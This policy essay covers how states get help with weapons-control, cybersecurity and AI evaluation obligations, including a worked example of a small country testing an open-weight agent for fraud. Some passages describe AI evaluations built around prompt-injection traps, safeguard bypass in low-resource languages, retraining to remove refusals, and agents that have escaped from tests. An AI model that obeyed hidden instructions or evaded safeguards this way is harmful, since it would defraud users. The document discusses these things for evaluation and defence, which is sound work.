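Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, led to a long-running service that matches states' requests for help with providers. The resolution obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, meaning people and groups acting without a state's lawful authority. Governments must guard dangerous materials, police their borders, control exports and outlaw the acquisition of these weapons by such actors. A committee of the Council's fifteen members, supported by up to nine experts, follows their progress. The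 committee can help a government write a report or a request for assistance, but it has no fund to pay for laboratory fences or border scanners.

### Duties that most states never negotiated

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all UN members. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that this was quicker than negotiating a treaty. The Council's members voted unanimously, but other UN members had no vote. According to the International Peace Institute's *Expert Group of the 1540 Committee* (2012), some states objected that the Council was acting as a legislature, as it had in an earlier resolution on terrorism.

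Under resolution 1540, a small country with no weapons industry could be required to write export controls by a decision it had no vote on, whereas it could have negotiated the text of a treaty and refused to sign it. The 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* justifies the broad scope on the grounds that smugglers can move materials through any country. That is a good reason for the duty, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how the Council imposed it.

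To ease these concerns, the Council added a paragraph recognising that some states may need assistance and inviting others to offer it. The paragraph does not oblige anyone to help, and the duties apply whether or not help comes. If a few governments wrote frontier AI rules for everyone else, they could expect the same objection, and inviting donors to help would probably not satisfy the critics for long.

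### What the committee knows about each country

The committee records each country's measures in a matrix, using information from governments and international organisations. The entries for Maravia might look like this:

| Duty | Entry | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Outlaw biological weapons | X | The committee has found a relevant law |
| Guard laboratories that store dangerous pathogens | ? | Maravia cited a general health law that may not apply |
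| Account for nuclear material | NA | Maravia has stated in a legally binding document that it has none |
| Punish illegal exports | Blank | Nobody has supplied or found any information |

An X does not mean that Maravia fully complies, because the law may have no inspectors to enforce it. A blank may mean either that Maravia has no penalties or that it has not reported them.

The committee's last full review, in 2022, put worldwide implementation at 56 percent, up about 6 percent since 2016. The Stimson Center (2024), an American research organisation, points out that this is just the share of fields in the matrix with an entry. It does not show whether the measures work. If Maravia passed a law on illegal exports, its share would rise before customs officers began enforcing the law.

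By November 2025, 185 states had reported to the 1540 Committee at least once and eight never had, according to its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). Only 39 states had submitted a voluntary action plan, which is more useful to a provider than a report because it sets out what a government intends to do and in what order.

### How a request reaches a provider

Suppose Maravia wants help guarding its pathogen laboratories. A guide by the UN's crime and justice research institute, UNICRI (2024), describes the procedure, and the committee's own account adds what happens after the request arrives:

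1. Maravia decides whether it wants the committee's experts to help with paperwork, or a provider to supply something larger, such as training, equipment or a draft law.
2. It fills in a template that asks for the relevant paragraph of the resolution, the aim, a detailed description of the help and any related help it has already received. The experts can assist with this.
3. It sends the request through its diplomats in New York, or includes it in a national report or action plan.
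4. The committee circulates the request to the governments and organisations that have offered assistance and publishes it online.
5. If a provider is interested, it and Maravia agree on the work and the provider finds the money.

The form's question about earlier help is an easy way to avoid duplication. If one donor has already paid for the fences, another can train the guards. But this only works if the official filling in the form knows what help other ministries have received.

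### Why so few requests lead to projects

In November 2025 the committee listed 66 providers of help, 46 states and 20 organisations. It received five new requests that year.

But there can be a shortage even when many providers offer help, because most will not suit a given request. Suppose that 12 of the 66 work on laboratory security, six of those work in Maravia's region, and three of those six have money left this year. Language and dates could rule out some of the remaining three.

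In 2021, the Stimson Center found that formal requests for assistance were going unmatched even though hundreds of assistance activities were on offer around the world. The center says the committee itself attributes this partly to many governments asking for help in very general terms, without connecting the request to a national plan. A provider that receives a request for "capacity-building in biosecurity" can't tell whether the government needs legal help or physical security equipment.

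Publication may make this worse. Maravia's officials might state in a precise request that three laboratories have no guards at night, but they would be foolish to put that on a public website. A careful government therefore has good reason to leave out the detail that the template is meant to collect.

The committee also has trouble finding out what happens to requests, because it depends on feedback from the governments that made them. Only two gave any in the year to November 2024, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2024), although UNICRI's chart from June 2024 appears to show 29 requests. Some of the other governments may have found help elsewhere without telling the committee, and some may have given up. The WTO has the same problem with customs reforms.

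National contact points could supply some of the missing information. By late 2025, 156 states had named one, and the committee runs training courses for them. *1540 Points of Contact (POCs)* (Gahlaut, 2022), based on a survey of these officials for the Stimson Center, describes them as an under-used resource.

Reform has been slow. In a background paper for its 2016 review, the 1540 Committee asked how to improve matching and deliver help promptly. The committee's experts presented a paper on the problem in August 2021, and members discussed new procedures in August and October 2023, according to the committee's meeting summaries. They approved an update in November 2024, more than eight years after the question came up in the review. The committee decides by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can hold up a change.

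The update is meant to speed up the sharing of requests and the delivery of help, but there is little evidence yet on whether it has. The number of new requests isn't enough to tell, because a government that expects no answer may not ask. The United Nations reported that in August 2025, more than twenty years after the resolution, delegates from Sierra Leone and South Korea were still stressing the need for technical assistance.

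Politics also interrupts the work. When the committee's annual briefing was due in March 2026, the Council had not yet appointed that year's committee chairs, so the United States gave the briefing as Council president, according to the UN disarmament office's newsletter, *1540er* (UNODA, 2026). Many Council members stressed preparations for the next full review, in 2027. That review could usefully report how many requests led to a finished project and how long each took.

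### Nuclear security plans that stay confidential

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with the problem of publicity by keeping the details secret. It agrees an Integrated Nuclear Security Support Plan with each government that wants one, and more than 80 governments have agreed one.

Officials first answer detailed questions about their country's laws, its protection of nuclear and radioactive material, and its ability to detect smuggling and respond to it. They then meet IAEA staff to agree on a list of actions, with dates and who is responsible for each. The government formally accepts the plan, and both sides update it as the work proceeds. The IAEA can pay for some of the actions from a fund, but the fund relies on voluntary contributions, and donors often restrict how the agency can spend them.

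Confidentiality makes it much safer for a government to admit a weakness to the IAEA, because it protects the government from thieves who could exploit the weakness as well as from punishment. An official who would write only "biosecurity support" on a public form can tell the IAEA about a specific problem, such as a door that doesn't lock. The IAEA also helps write the plan and tracks its progress, so it doesn't have to wait for a diplomat to send feedback.

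The drawback is that almost nobody else can check the result. Donors do not automatically see the plan, so two may offer the same radiation detectors unless the government or the IAEA tells them about each other. Neighbouring countries cannot see whether Maravia has guarded its material, though they would suffer if a thief took it. A government can also leave an embarrassing action unfinished for ten years without facing public pressure. Researchers cannot use the plans' contents to compare countries that have plans with those that don't.

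Governments can publish some information without helping thieves. They can usually advertise that they lack a training course, for example, but not that a laboratory is unguarded. Several governments that invited separate IAEA advisory missions on physical protection have released edited versions of the reports. Maravia could likewise announce that it had finished 14 of the 20 actions in its plan, and which of the rest needed a donor, without naming the sites.

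### Cybersecurity: a review before the request

Resolution 1540 starts from a fixed list of duties, but international cybersecurity assistance mostly doesn't. A government may therefore know that criminals keep breaking into its hospitals' computers without knowing what help to ask for.

The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre developed the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model to help with this. Reviewers examine policy, public awareness, education and skills, law, and technical standards. They rate each aspect at one of five stages:

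| Stage | Roughly what it means |
|---|---|
| Start-up | Little or nothing exists beyond early discussion |
| Formative | Some work has begun, but it is new or disorganised |
| Established | The main elements exist and work |
| Strategic | The country has chosen its priorities and spends accordingly |
| Dynamic | It can change course quickly when threats change |

A country has to meet all the requirements of a stage to reach it. Suppose the established stage for incident response requires a national team, trained staff and agreed procedures. A country that has the team and the staff but no agreed procedures stays at the formative stage, and the reviewers can recommend writing the procedures.

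The government invites the review. Researchers read public documents, then spend about three days interviewing groups of officials, police, companies, universities and others. Speaking to several groups lets the researchers check one account against another. For example, a bank may never have heard of the emergency team that a ministry describes as fully working. The report ends with recommendations, and the government can comment on a draft. The centre and its partners have reviewed more than 80 countries.

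Ghana shows how a review can lead to a project. A team from the Oxford centre, working with the World Bank, reviewed the country's cybersecurity in January 2018. Ghana then revised its national cybersecurity strategy, joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention that December and passed a Cybersecurity Act in 2020. The act created a regulator, the Cyber Security Authority, which opened in 2021. The EU and the Council of Europe supported training for judges, prosecutors and police.

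Ghana already had ties to some of the organisations that could meet its needs. The World Bank took part in the review and was already financing a digital government project in the country. The European training project had also begun before the review. A funder that hears officials explain a problem needs a template less, and can say immediately whether it would pay for the solution.

The review's effect is also hard to isolate, because Ghana had been working on cybersecurity before the reviewers came and might have passed the law anyway. Its score on an index by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, rose from about 33 percent in 2017 to 87 percent in 2020. The index mostly counts laws, institutions and other commitments that governments report, so the higher score is good evidence that Ghana adopted such measures but weak evidence that computer break-ins fell.

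### A clearing house and a list of projects

Countries that have not found a funder can use the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which governments, companies and international organisations launched in The Hague in 2015. A member country describes its need to the forum's clearing house, and staff look for other members with the right expertise or money. The staff then bring the parties together and help them refine the request. The parties negotiate the project themselves, because the forum does not normally pay for it.

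The conversation is the main advantage over circulating a form. If Maravia asks for a "national cyber centre", an experienced adviser can ask who would work there and discover that Maravia needs to train five people who already have jobs. A provider can say that it has no money until next year but could send one trainer in May.

The forum's Cybil portal lists hundreds of cybersecurity projects by country, subject, funder and provider. A donor planning a course in Maravia can search it to see whether somebody taught the same course there last year. The Global Partnership's *1540 Assistance Support Initiative Database* is a similar tool for weapons controls. The Stimson Center developed it with the committee and its experts, and Canada funds it.

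These databases contain only what somebody has entered. A donor may forget to add a small project, or list a planned course that never took place. The databases also record activities rather than results. Two entries for police training in Maravia might mean donors wasted money on a duplicate course, or that the second course trained officers who had missed the first.

In 2021, Creese, Dutton and colleagues, some of whom work at the Oxford centre, compared 73 countries and found that those with more mature cybersecurity capacity had better outcomes, after allowing for other national characteristics. This is some reason to think the reviewers measure things that matter. But the comparison did not test whether a review or a clearing house made any country more secure, and the centre has an interest in favourable findings.

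Progress is also uneven. The Inter-American Development Bank and the Organization of American States used the Oxford model to assess 32 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, and found in 2020 that 20 had some form of national incident response team but only seven had a plan to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids. A response team is easier for a country to set up and for a donor to fund than a plan that every electricity company has to follow.

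### What a matching service for AI would have to do

An AI matching service could copy most of these arrangements cheaply. If a case officer costs $120,000 a year and handles 20 requests in that time, each request costs $6,000, or 4 percent of the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for an experienced evaluator. The case officer would cover her cost if she prevented one evaluator in 25 from spending a year in the wrong place.

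Her first job would be to improve the request. Suppose Maravia's AI regulator needs to judge developers' tests for biological risks.

| Question | Answer nobody can act on | Answer a provider can act on |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing? | AI safety capacity | Nobody can tell whether a biological test is weak |
| What help do you want? | Training and support | One biologist for three months, from March |
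| Who will learn? | Relevant officials | Two named employees, free for three days a week |
| What access do you have? | To be confirmed | Written permission to test one model |
| What have others supplied? | Various workshops | A general AI course in 2026, with no biology |
| How will you know it worked? | Greater awareness | Both employees find a planted flaw in an unfamiliar test |

Maravia's officials should write the request together with an expert who will not supply the help. On their own, the officials may not know that they need a biologist. A provider that writes the request for them may describe whatever it already offers, as some donors do in customs reform. The expert should also ask whether the real obstacle is a missing law or an unwilling minister.

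The service would need two versions of each request. The public version could state the subject, the dates and the kind of specialist needed. The full version would go only to providers that Maravia had approved. Outsiders could then count unmet requests without learning which dangerous test a regulator cannot judge.

The case officer should then follow the request until somebody closes it. She could ask each provider for a yes or no within 30 days, so that nobody mistakes silence for interest, and call Maravia herself instead of waiting for a report. If no provider agrees, she should tell Maravia and record why, because a lack of available biologists before September calls for a different response from a regulator's lack of permission to test the model.

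To avoid duplication, she would have to know about promised help as well as finished projects. Two governments might each be planning to send Maravia a biologist while nobody is planning to send a security specialist. She could see this in a private list of provisional offers while the governments still had time to change their plans, whereas a public database would show it only after both had announced their projects.

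Neither Maravia nor the provider should decide alone that the gap has closed. Maravia may want to please a donor or move on to its next request, and the provider wants to report a success to whoever paid. Somebody else could give the two employees the unfamiliar test with the planted flaw when the biologist leaves, and a harder test six months later. If one of the employees has left to work for a developer by then, Maravia has a gap again, even though the provider did everything it promised.

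## AI safety institutes: sharing tests, tools and access to models

A matching service could only introduce Maravia to people who know how to test AI models, and few governments employ any. Those that do mostly employ them in AI safety institutes. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025 and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

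### What the members have agreed and published

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the British institute (UK AISI) in February 2026, lists eight points on which the members agree. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, calls this consensus preliminary. It is also modest, since few scientists would object to any of it. But a new regulator can use it as a checklist, which a developer's report would fail if it gave no estimate of uncertainty.

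The network's first full guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It explains how to choose an existing test, get the model to perform as well as it can, and find mistakes in the test code. It does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, trials of how much a model helps people do a task, or how to interpret results. Maravia's regulator could use it to run a multiple-choice biology test, but would still not know whether a score of 70 percent meant the model was dangerous.

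NAAIMES recognises that governments outside the network also need good evaluators. Non-members can use the guide and download the members' software and some of their test questions, but they get no staff, computing time or unreleased models, and no vote on what the network tests next. The network has no Latin American member and only one from Africa.

### Testing AI agents in nine languages

The members have published three joint tests. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, a July 2025 test of AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of personal information, and Britain led a part on cybersecurity.

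In Singapore's part, the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents could use simulated tools, such as a fake email account. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and a safe agent would refuse them. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent would pass if it did the job and ignored the instruction. A third kind required the agent to notice a risk for itself, such as a password in a message it was about to post.

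The larger model, whose weights are not public, passed an average of about 46 percent of the tasks, and the smaller open-weight model passed about 23 percent. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for both models or every kind of task.

An agent could fail a task without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks broke down. The testers ran each model only once in each language. If the tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46 percent on 156 of them would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little.

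The exercise is more informative about how to test, which was its main purpose. Two other models marked the agents' behaviour, and people who knew the languages marked it separately. The better of the two marking models disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The marking models were usually too lenient. For example, they classed one task's request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

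Automatic marking had worked better in the previous exercise, which tested ordinary chat in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreement between automatic and human marking was below 19 percent in every language. The marking model's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. A regulator can therefore use automatic marking to save time, but needs native speakers to check a good share of the results, especially for agents.

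### Who ran the models

A country can take part in a joint test without learning to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports on all three exercises to identify what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests of their own in the agent exercise. The reports contain no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three.

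Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, and also translated and marked answers in Kiswahili. Only one other institute that wasn't leading contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own software and supplied the scoring rules. The reports don't show that Kenya could repeat the test next year without Singapore.

Adan and colleagues call this a control gap. They caution that a role may have existed without being recorded, and that Kenya or Canada may have preferred to specialise. Lack of money is not the whole explanation, since Canada is rich and could presumably have rented the computers.

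They also studied twelve evaluation projects about Africa. Only two had high independence, meaning that no company or foreign partner could stop the African teams from designing, running or publishing the work. One was Sunbird AI in Uganda, whose study of speech recognition needed about 20 hours on an advanced chip. That would cost about $40 at the $2 an hour assumed for Tarnwell. The other was a group of South African universities that used their own computers and paid for some cloud services. Teams that relied on free credits from AI companies could publish what they liked, but had to apply again when the credits ran out.

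Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Speech recognition is also much cheaper to test than a frontier model. Still, these cases are a good reason to have a country's own staff run the tests, even if others could run them faster.

### What a country can copy

| Kind of help | Can Maravia copy it? | What it would still need |
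|---|---|---|
| Testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot | Yes, for free | Engineers who can use it |
| Public test questions | Yes, for free | Native speakers to adapt them |
| Guides and courses | Yes, cheaply | Staff with time to practise |
| Models with public weights | Yes, usually for free | Computers to run them |
| Computing | No | A budget or a lender |
| Experienced evaluators | Only by training people for years | Somebody to learn from |
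| Weapons tests that use classified knowledge | No | Trust and a security clearance |
| Unreleased models | No | The developer's consent, or a law it will obey |

A provider gives up little by sharing anything in the top half of the table, because it can still use what it shares. An hour of a biologist's time or of computing, however, is no longer available to anyone else, which may be why institutes give those mostly to close partners. Under an agreement between Britain and Canada, the two countries' institutes exchange staff, and the British one shares its priority access to a national computing resource, according to the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry. Canada is also spending $50 million on expanding its institute, so it has much more to offer in return than Maravia does.

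Freely available test questions are also the most likely to leak into a model's training data, so a country that wants to keep testing new models has to write some of its own and keep them private.

### What the British and American institutes should share

The British and American institutes have the most to share, because frontier developers operate in both countries and both institutes have tested unreleased models. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that they ask whether each piece of information might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help somebody build a more capable model or misuse one.

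| Risk | Examples | What she recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Testing standards, software, advice on running an institute, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole network |
| Uncertain | Detailed test methods, results for released models, forecasts of what models will be able to do | Decide case by case |
| High | Unreleased models and their test results, company secrets, detailed reports of break-ins at developers | Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

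Institutes have good selfish reasons to share. If governments test in similar ways, developers don't have to satisfy a different set of demands in each country, and have less reason to move to the one with the weakest rules. Other institutes can also take over some of the work.

The main danger of sharing tests is that a good test of a harmful ability can also be a guide to using it. To find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack, testers work out how to get the best attack plan from it, and a criminal could use the same method. A hostile government might learn from the result alone which model is worth stealing. Companies may also stop cooperating with an institute that passes on their secrets, unless the law requires them to continue. A less obvious risk is that every institute might copy the same test and therefore miss the same problem.

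The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) argues for openness with exceptions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says evaluators should explain what they tested and how, but withhold sensitive details, such as questions about chemical or biological weapons and newly discovered ways around a model's safeguards.

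This is sensible for a published report, but it doesn't help Maravia's staff much if they have never seen a good biological test. An institute could teach them with a harmless subject, for example by building a test about brewing yeast in which nobody tried to stop the model from refusing, and asking them to find the mistake. They would learn to recognise a badly run test without learning anything about pathogens. They still wouldn't know which steps in making a weapon are hard, so Maravia would have to accept the judgement of an institute that does on that.

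Thurnherr wrote from the point of view of British and American interests, from which a small country outside the network comes last for sharing, because it has little to give back and is one more place from which secrets could leak. NIST also says openly that the American institute will advocate for US interests in the network. Maravia can expect the free software, but it shouldn't plan on receiving anything from the bottom row of Thurnherr's table.

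### Why a company lets testers in

Safety institutes have mostly depended on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Eight large developers agreed in 2023 to let Britain's institute test their models before launch, but The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported the following year that the institute had had difficulty getting access. The EU's AI Office now has the legal power to demand access to models covered by EU law.

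Legal power over developers is more useful to a country with a large market. A developer that refused the AI Office could lose its customers across the EU. If Maravia passed the same law but brought in only 0.1 percent of a developer's revenue, the developer might stop serving it rather than comply. India and Brazil are in a stronger position. They rank second and third after the United States in visits to ChatGPT, with 16 and 5.8 percent of the total, according to *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's 2026 report for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Neither belongs to the network, but both probably have more bargaining power than some of its members. Small countries could gain some of that power by making the same request together.

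A developer also has to trust testers to keep its secrets, and testers need to keep some information from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements neglect the testers' privacy in particular. If Maravia sent its private test questions to a developer's servers, the developer could train its next model to answer them safely.

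Companies may also grant access because they benefit from it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by the American and British institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems. OpenAI has an interest in appearing cooperative, but expert testers plausibly do find problems a company wants to know about. Beginners in Maravia would find fewer. This is a hard problem for any new institute, because its staff need practice on good models to become useful testers, but companies won't give them access until they are.

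A government can get access to models more easily when a developer is based in its country. Canada's institute has signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. A country without a developer has no such company to sign with, but it can test models that are already public and ask other governments what they found in models that aren't. It also has full legal power over the banks, phone companies and ministries that use a model on its territory, which is often enough to prevent the harm there.

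### Assurance in developing economies

Dias interviewed 20 people who do AI assurance in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. She uses the term to mean assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and reporting the result, whether the developer or an outsider does it. Many named access to computing power as a major obstacle. Dias cites a study that found that 75 percent of the world's clusters of AI chips are in the United States and 15 percent are in China. Querying a company's model can also cost thousands of dollars.

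Adapting a test for another country takes longer than translating it. A widely used American test of bias covers race, religion and disability, but not caste. Before researchers could use it to test a model in India, they had to check every question template by hand, have people judge whether each one made sense there, translate the templates into seven languages, check the translations, and invent new ways to score the answers.

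Countries also fear different harms. People in Southeast Asia worry about criminals who use AI for scams, while Pacific island states worry more about the environment and indigenous languages. Dias therefore advises each government to decide which risks matter most to it before buying any tools. She also recommends training, steady funding, clear criteria and sharing resources with other countries.

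Her report describes the difficulties well, but it doesn't measure how common each one is, and 20 interviews would be too few to do so. The people interviewed also work in assurance and would gain from more spending on it. But officials have made similar complaints. IDinsight (2026), a research organisation, reports that governments at two meetings in Geneva that year repeatedly raised their lack of a dependable way to evaluate AI systems.

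Much of this assurance concerns fairness or quality rather than frontier AI safety obligations. For example, a government could follow all of Dias's advice and produce an excellent test of whether a hiring system discriminates by caste. But the staff who built that test could learn to test for large-scale fraud, because they would already know how to adapt questions and check an automatic marker.

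### Appia: reports that other countries can reuse

Maravia would need to test less if it could rely on reports from elsewhere. That is difficult now because two evaluators may test the same model with different tools and time limits, and describe their work differently. The Appia Foundation, which began in 2026, plans to address this by turning international standards into detailed criteria for assessing models, the infrastructure that runs them, and the products that companies build on them. A regulator in Maravia could then interpret a report written by an assessor in Canada.

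The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software projects, hosts Appia. OpenAI says it helped found Appia, but does not name the other founders or the funders in its announcement, or explain who will vote on the criteria. Those details matter because OpenAI will presumably want its own models to pass. OpenAI knows a lot about testing, and it would be silly to write the criteria without any developers. But a government should find out how many votes developers have before it accepts a certificate instead of a test.

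The criteria may also be easier to meet than they look, because an assessor can confirm that a developer ran a test for biological risks, recorded its methods and had someone review the results, even if the test was too easy. Maravia would need at least one person who could tell whether a test was hard enough, and Appia, which plans to write the criteria, does not plan to provide one.

### Maravia tests an open-weight model

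Suppose Tarnwell, the invented company in Lisbon, has finished its staged release and published its model's weights. Maravia's largest phone company uses the model in an assistant that can send messages and make payments for two million customers. A new law requires Maravia's AI regulator to assess any model with more than a million users for severe risks, starting with large-scale fraud. The regulator has until 30 June to assess this model.

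According to UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision they have to make and run a quick test first. In this case, the regulator has to decide whether the assistant may keep making payments by itself. Its two employees try twenty scams in two days, and nine work, which is enough to justify a proper test.

The two employees already have much of what they need. Because the weights are public, they can test the model without Tarnwell's permission, and even retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, as a criminal might. Moonshot is free. Both speak Maravian, which no foreign evaluator does. But neither has tested an agent, and the network's guide doesn't cover agents. They still need help from an experienced evaluator and a small amount of computing power.

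**Who could provide it.** Singapore's institute is the obvious one to ask, since it led the fraud part of the joint test, but it has no duty to help a non-member. If it hasn't agreed within 30 days, the case officer at the matching service tries a university or a paid evaluator. The work might cost this much, using the prices from earlier examples where there are any:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
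|---|---|---|
| Visiting evaluator | 40 days at $1,200 | $48,000 |
| Marking by native speakers | 1,500 results × 2 people × 6 minutes = 300 hours at $20 | $6,000 |
| Computing | 1,500 runs × 3 minutes = 75 hours on eight chips at $2 each | $1,200 |
| **Total** | | **$55,200** |

The 1,500 runs cover 150 tasks in two languages. Each task is run five times in each language because an agent may refuse a scam once and carry it out the next time. The visitor accounts for 87 percent of the cost and computing is the cheapest part, so a donor that sent only computing credits would leave most of the cost uncovered.

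**On what terms.** Kenya's experience suggests what Maravia should ask for in writing:

- Its own employees choose the tasks and decide what counts as a failure.
- They run the tests on computers that Maravia rents, with the visitor sitting beside them.
- Maravia keeps the code, the translated tasks and the results.
- It can publish its findings without anyone's approval, but it gives Tarnwell and the phone company 30 days' warning of any scam that works.
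- The visitor answers questions for a year after leaving.

The regulator should also isolate the computers from the internet, since agents have escaped from tests before. The tools in the test are fake, so the agent doesn't need a connection.

**What the regulator does with the result.** Suppose the assistant carries out 40 percent of the test scams in Maravian and 25 percent in English. Nobody can withdraw the model's weights, but the regulator can order the phone company to ask customers to confirm every payment, and then test the assistant again. It can also send its results to the AI Office in Brussels, which supervises Tarnwell and probably has no staff who speak Maravian.

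**Whether the gap has closed.** The report to the phone company doesn't prove that the two employees can do this alone, because the visitor may have done the difficult parts. Three months later, an institute that took no part gives them an unfamiliar open-weight model and three weeks. Adan and colleagues list conditions for independent testing that the institute can adapt:

| Question | What would count as a yes |
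|---|---|
| Can they design a test? | They write ten new tasks and the rules for marking them |
| Can they run it? | They finish without help, on computers Maravia pays for |
| Will they still have access next year? | They have saved the weights, and the budget covers the computing |
| Is the test good enough? | They check the automatic marker in Maravian and find a planted flaw |
| Can they publish? | No provider or developer has to approve the report |

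The planted flaw could be based on a problem that Seah and colleagues met when they translated their tasks. A task asks the agent to send Amina's bank details to a stranger, but the translator has left her name as Anna in the simulated address book. The agent can't find Amina, so it sends nothing, and the automatic marker records a pass. An employee who looks only at the score will report that the model is safe, and will miss the attempt that is visible in the full record.

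If they succeed at all five, Maravia can assess open-weight models for fraud. It still can't judge whether Tarnwell's model would help someone make a biological weapon, and training two more employees to do that would take much longer than eight weeks. For now, Maravia should ask the AI Office what it found in Tarnwell's own tests.

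## The United Nations, China's new organisation and the question of whose help is accepted

Maravia could ask the European Union for test results, Singapore for an evaluator and China for a training course, but it might have reasons to distrust all three. A visiting expert learns what a regulator cannot do, and often brings software that the regulator's staff will use for years. Governments therefore care who sends help as well as how good it is. The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, both offer to connect poorer countries with help on AI and claim to represent far more of the world than the AI safety institutes do.

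### What the United Nations has proposed

The UN's plans began with its High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose experts served in a personal capacity. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. They included 48 of 54 countries in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 52 in the Eastern European and Western groups.

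The count is a good measure of who helped write the early principles on AI. It is a little unfair to the initiatives, because one was a statement by G7 ministers, which other countries could hardly have joined, and the sample leaves out regional agreements. It also doesn't measure who gets help. For example, signing the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit, another of the seven initiatives, did not entitle any country to an evaluator.

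The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a network for developing capacity and a global fund. In resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, the General Assembly settled how the panel and the dialogue would work. The network and the fund depend on voluntary contributions, so they are harder to start.

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes how the fund might work and sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to those that build leading models (tier 4). An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. In February 2026 the UN set a target of $3 billion.

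A target is not a budget, and the UN itself complained in 2025 that others had announced AI funds without saying where the money would come from. Its own ideas include a voluntary donation by large technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of some transactions. At the higher rate, raising the whole target would take

$3 billion ÷ 0.0005 = $6 trillion

in transactions, and any platform could decline to take part.

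Very little of the plan concerns frontier AI safety obligations. The minimum capacity the fund would pay for consists of skills, computing, data, models, a national strategy and international cooperation. The plan calls for regulators to learn enough to write good rules, but it does not aim to train anyone to judge a dangerous-capability evaluation. One of its success stories is a German course for policymakers, 87 percent of whose graduates reportedly implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. A government can implement such a strategy without employing anyone able to recognise a weak test of a model's biological capabilities.

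Adding safety would not cost much. The invented plan for Maravia's regulator, with two experienced evaluators and computing, came to $1.2 million over three years. The same plan for all 118 countries would cost $142 million, or less than 5 percent of $3 billion. But it would need 236 evaluators, more than five times the 42 external testers that the whole industry might need by the earlier rough estimate. A shortage of evaluators would limit the fund long before its budget did. If each pair served six neighbouring countries, 40 evaluators would be enough, so the fund should probably pay for regional teams and training.

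The United Nations also proposed a forum where donors would share their funding plans, and a service to match countries with donated computing, training and expertise. Both would cost little, and they would address the kind of duplication found in cybersecurity assistance.

### The panel and the dialogue

The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and two countries abstained. Support was broad but not universal, as about 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

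In November 2026 the panel published a brief on capacity-building, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises for UN staff. Most of the panel's brief concerns how countries can benefit from AI, and its main message is that they can do so without building frontier models. But the panel also found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training text, and it counts the ability to evaluate and govern AI as part of capacity. This supports Maravia's decision to test the phone company's assistant in Maravian. The panel summarises evidence and does not run projects, so somebody else has to send the evaluator.

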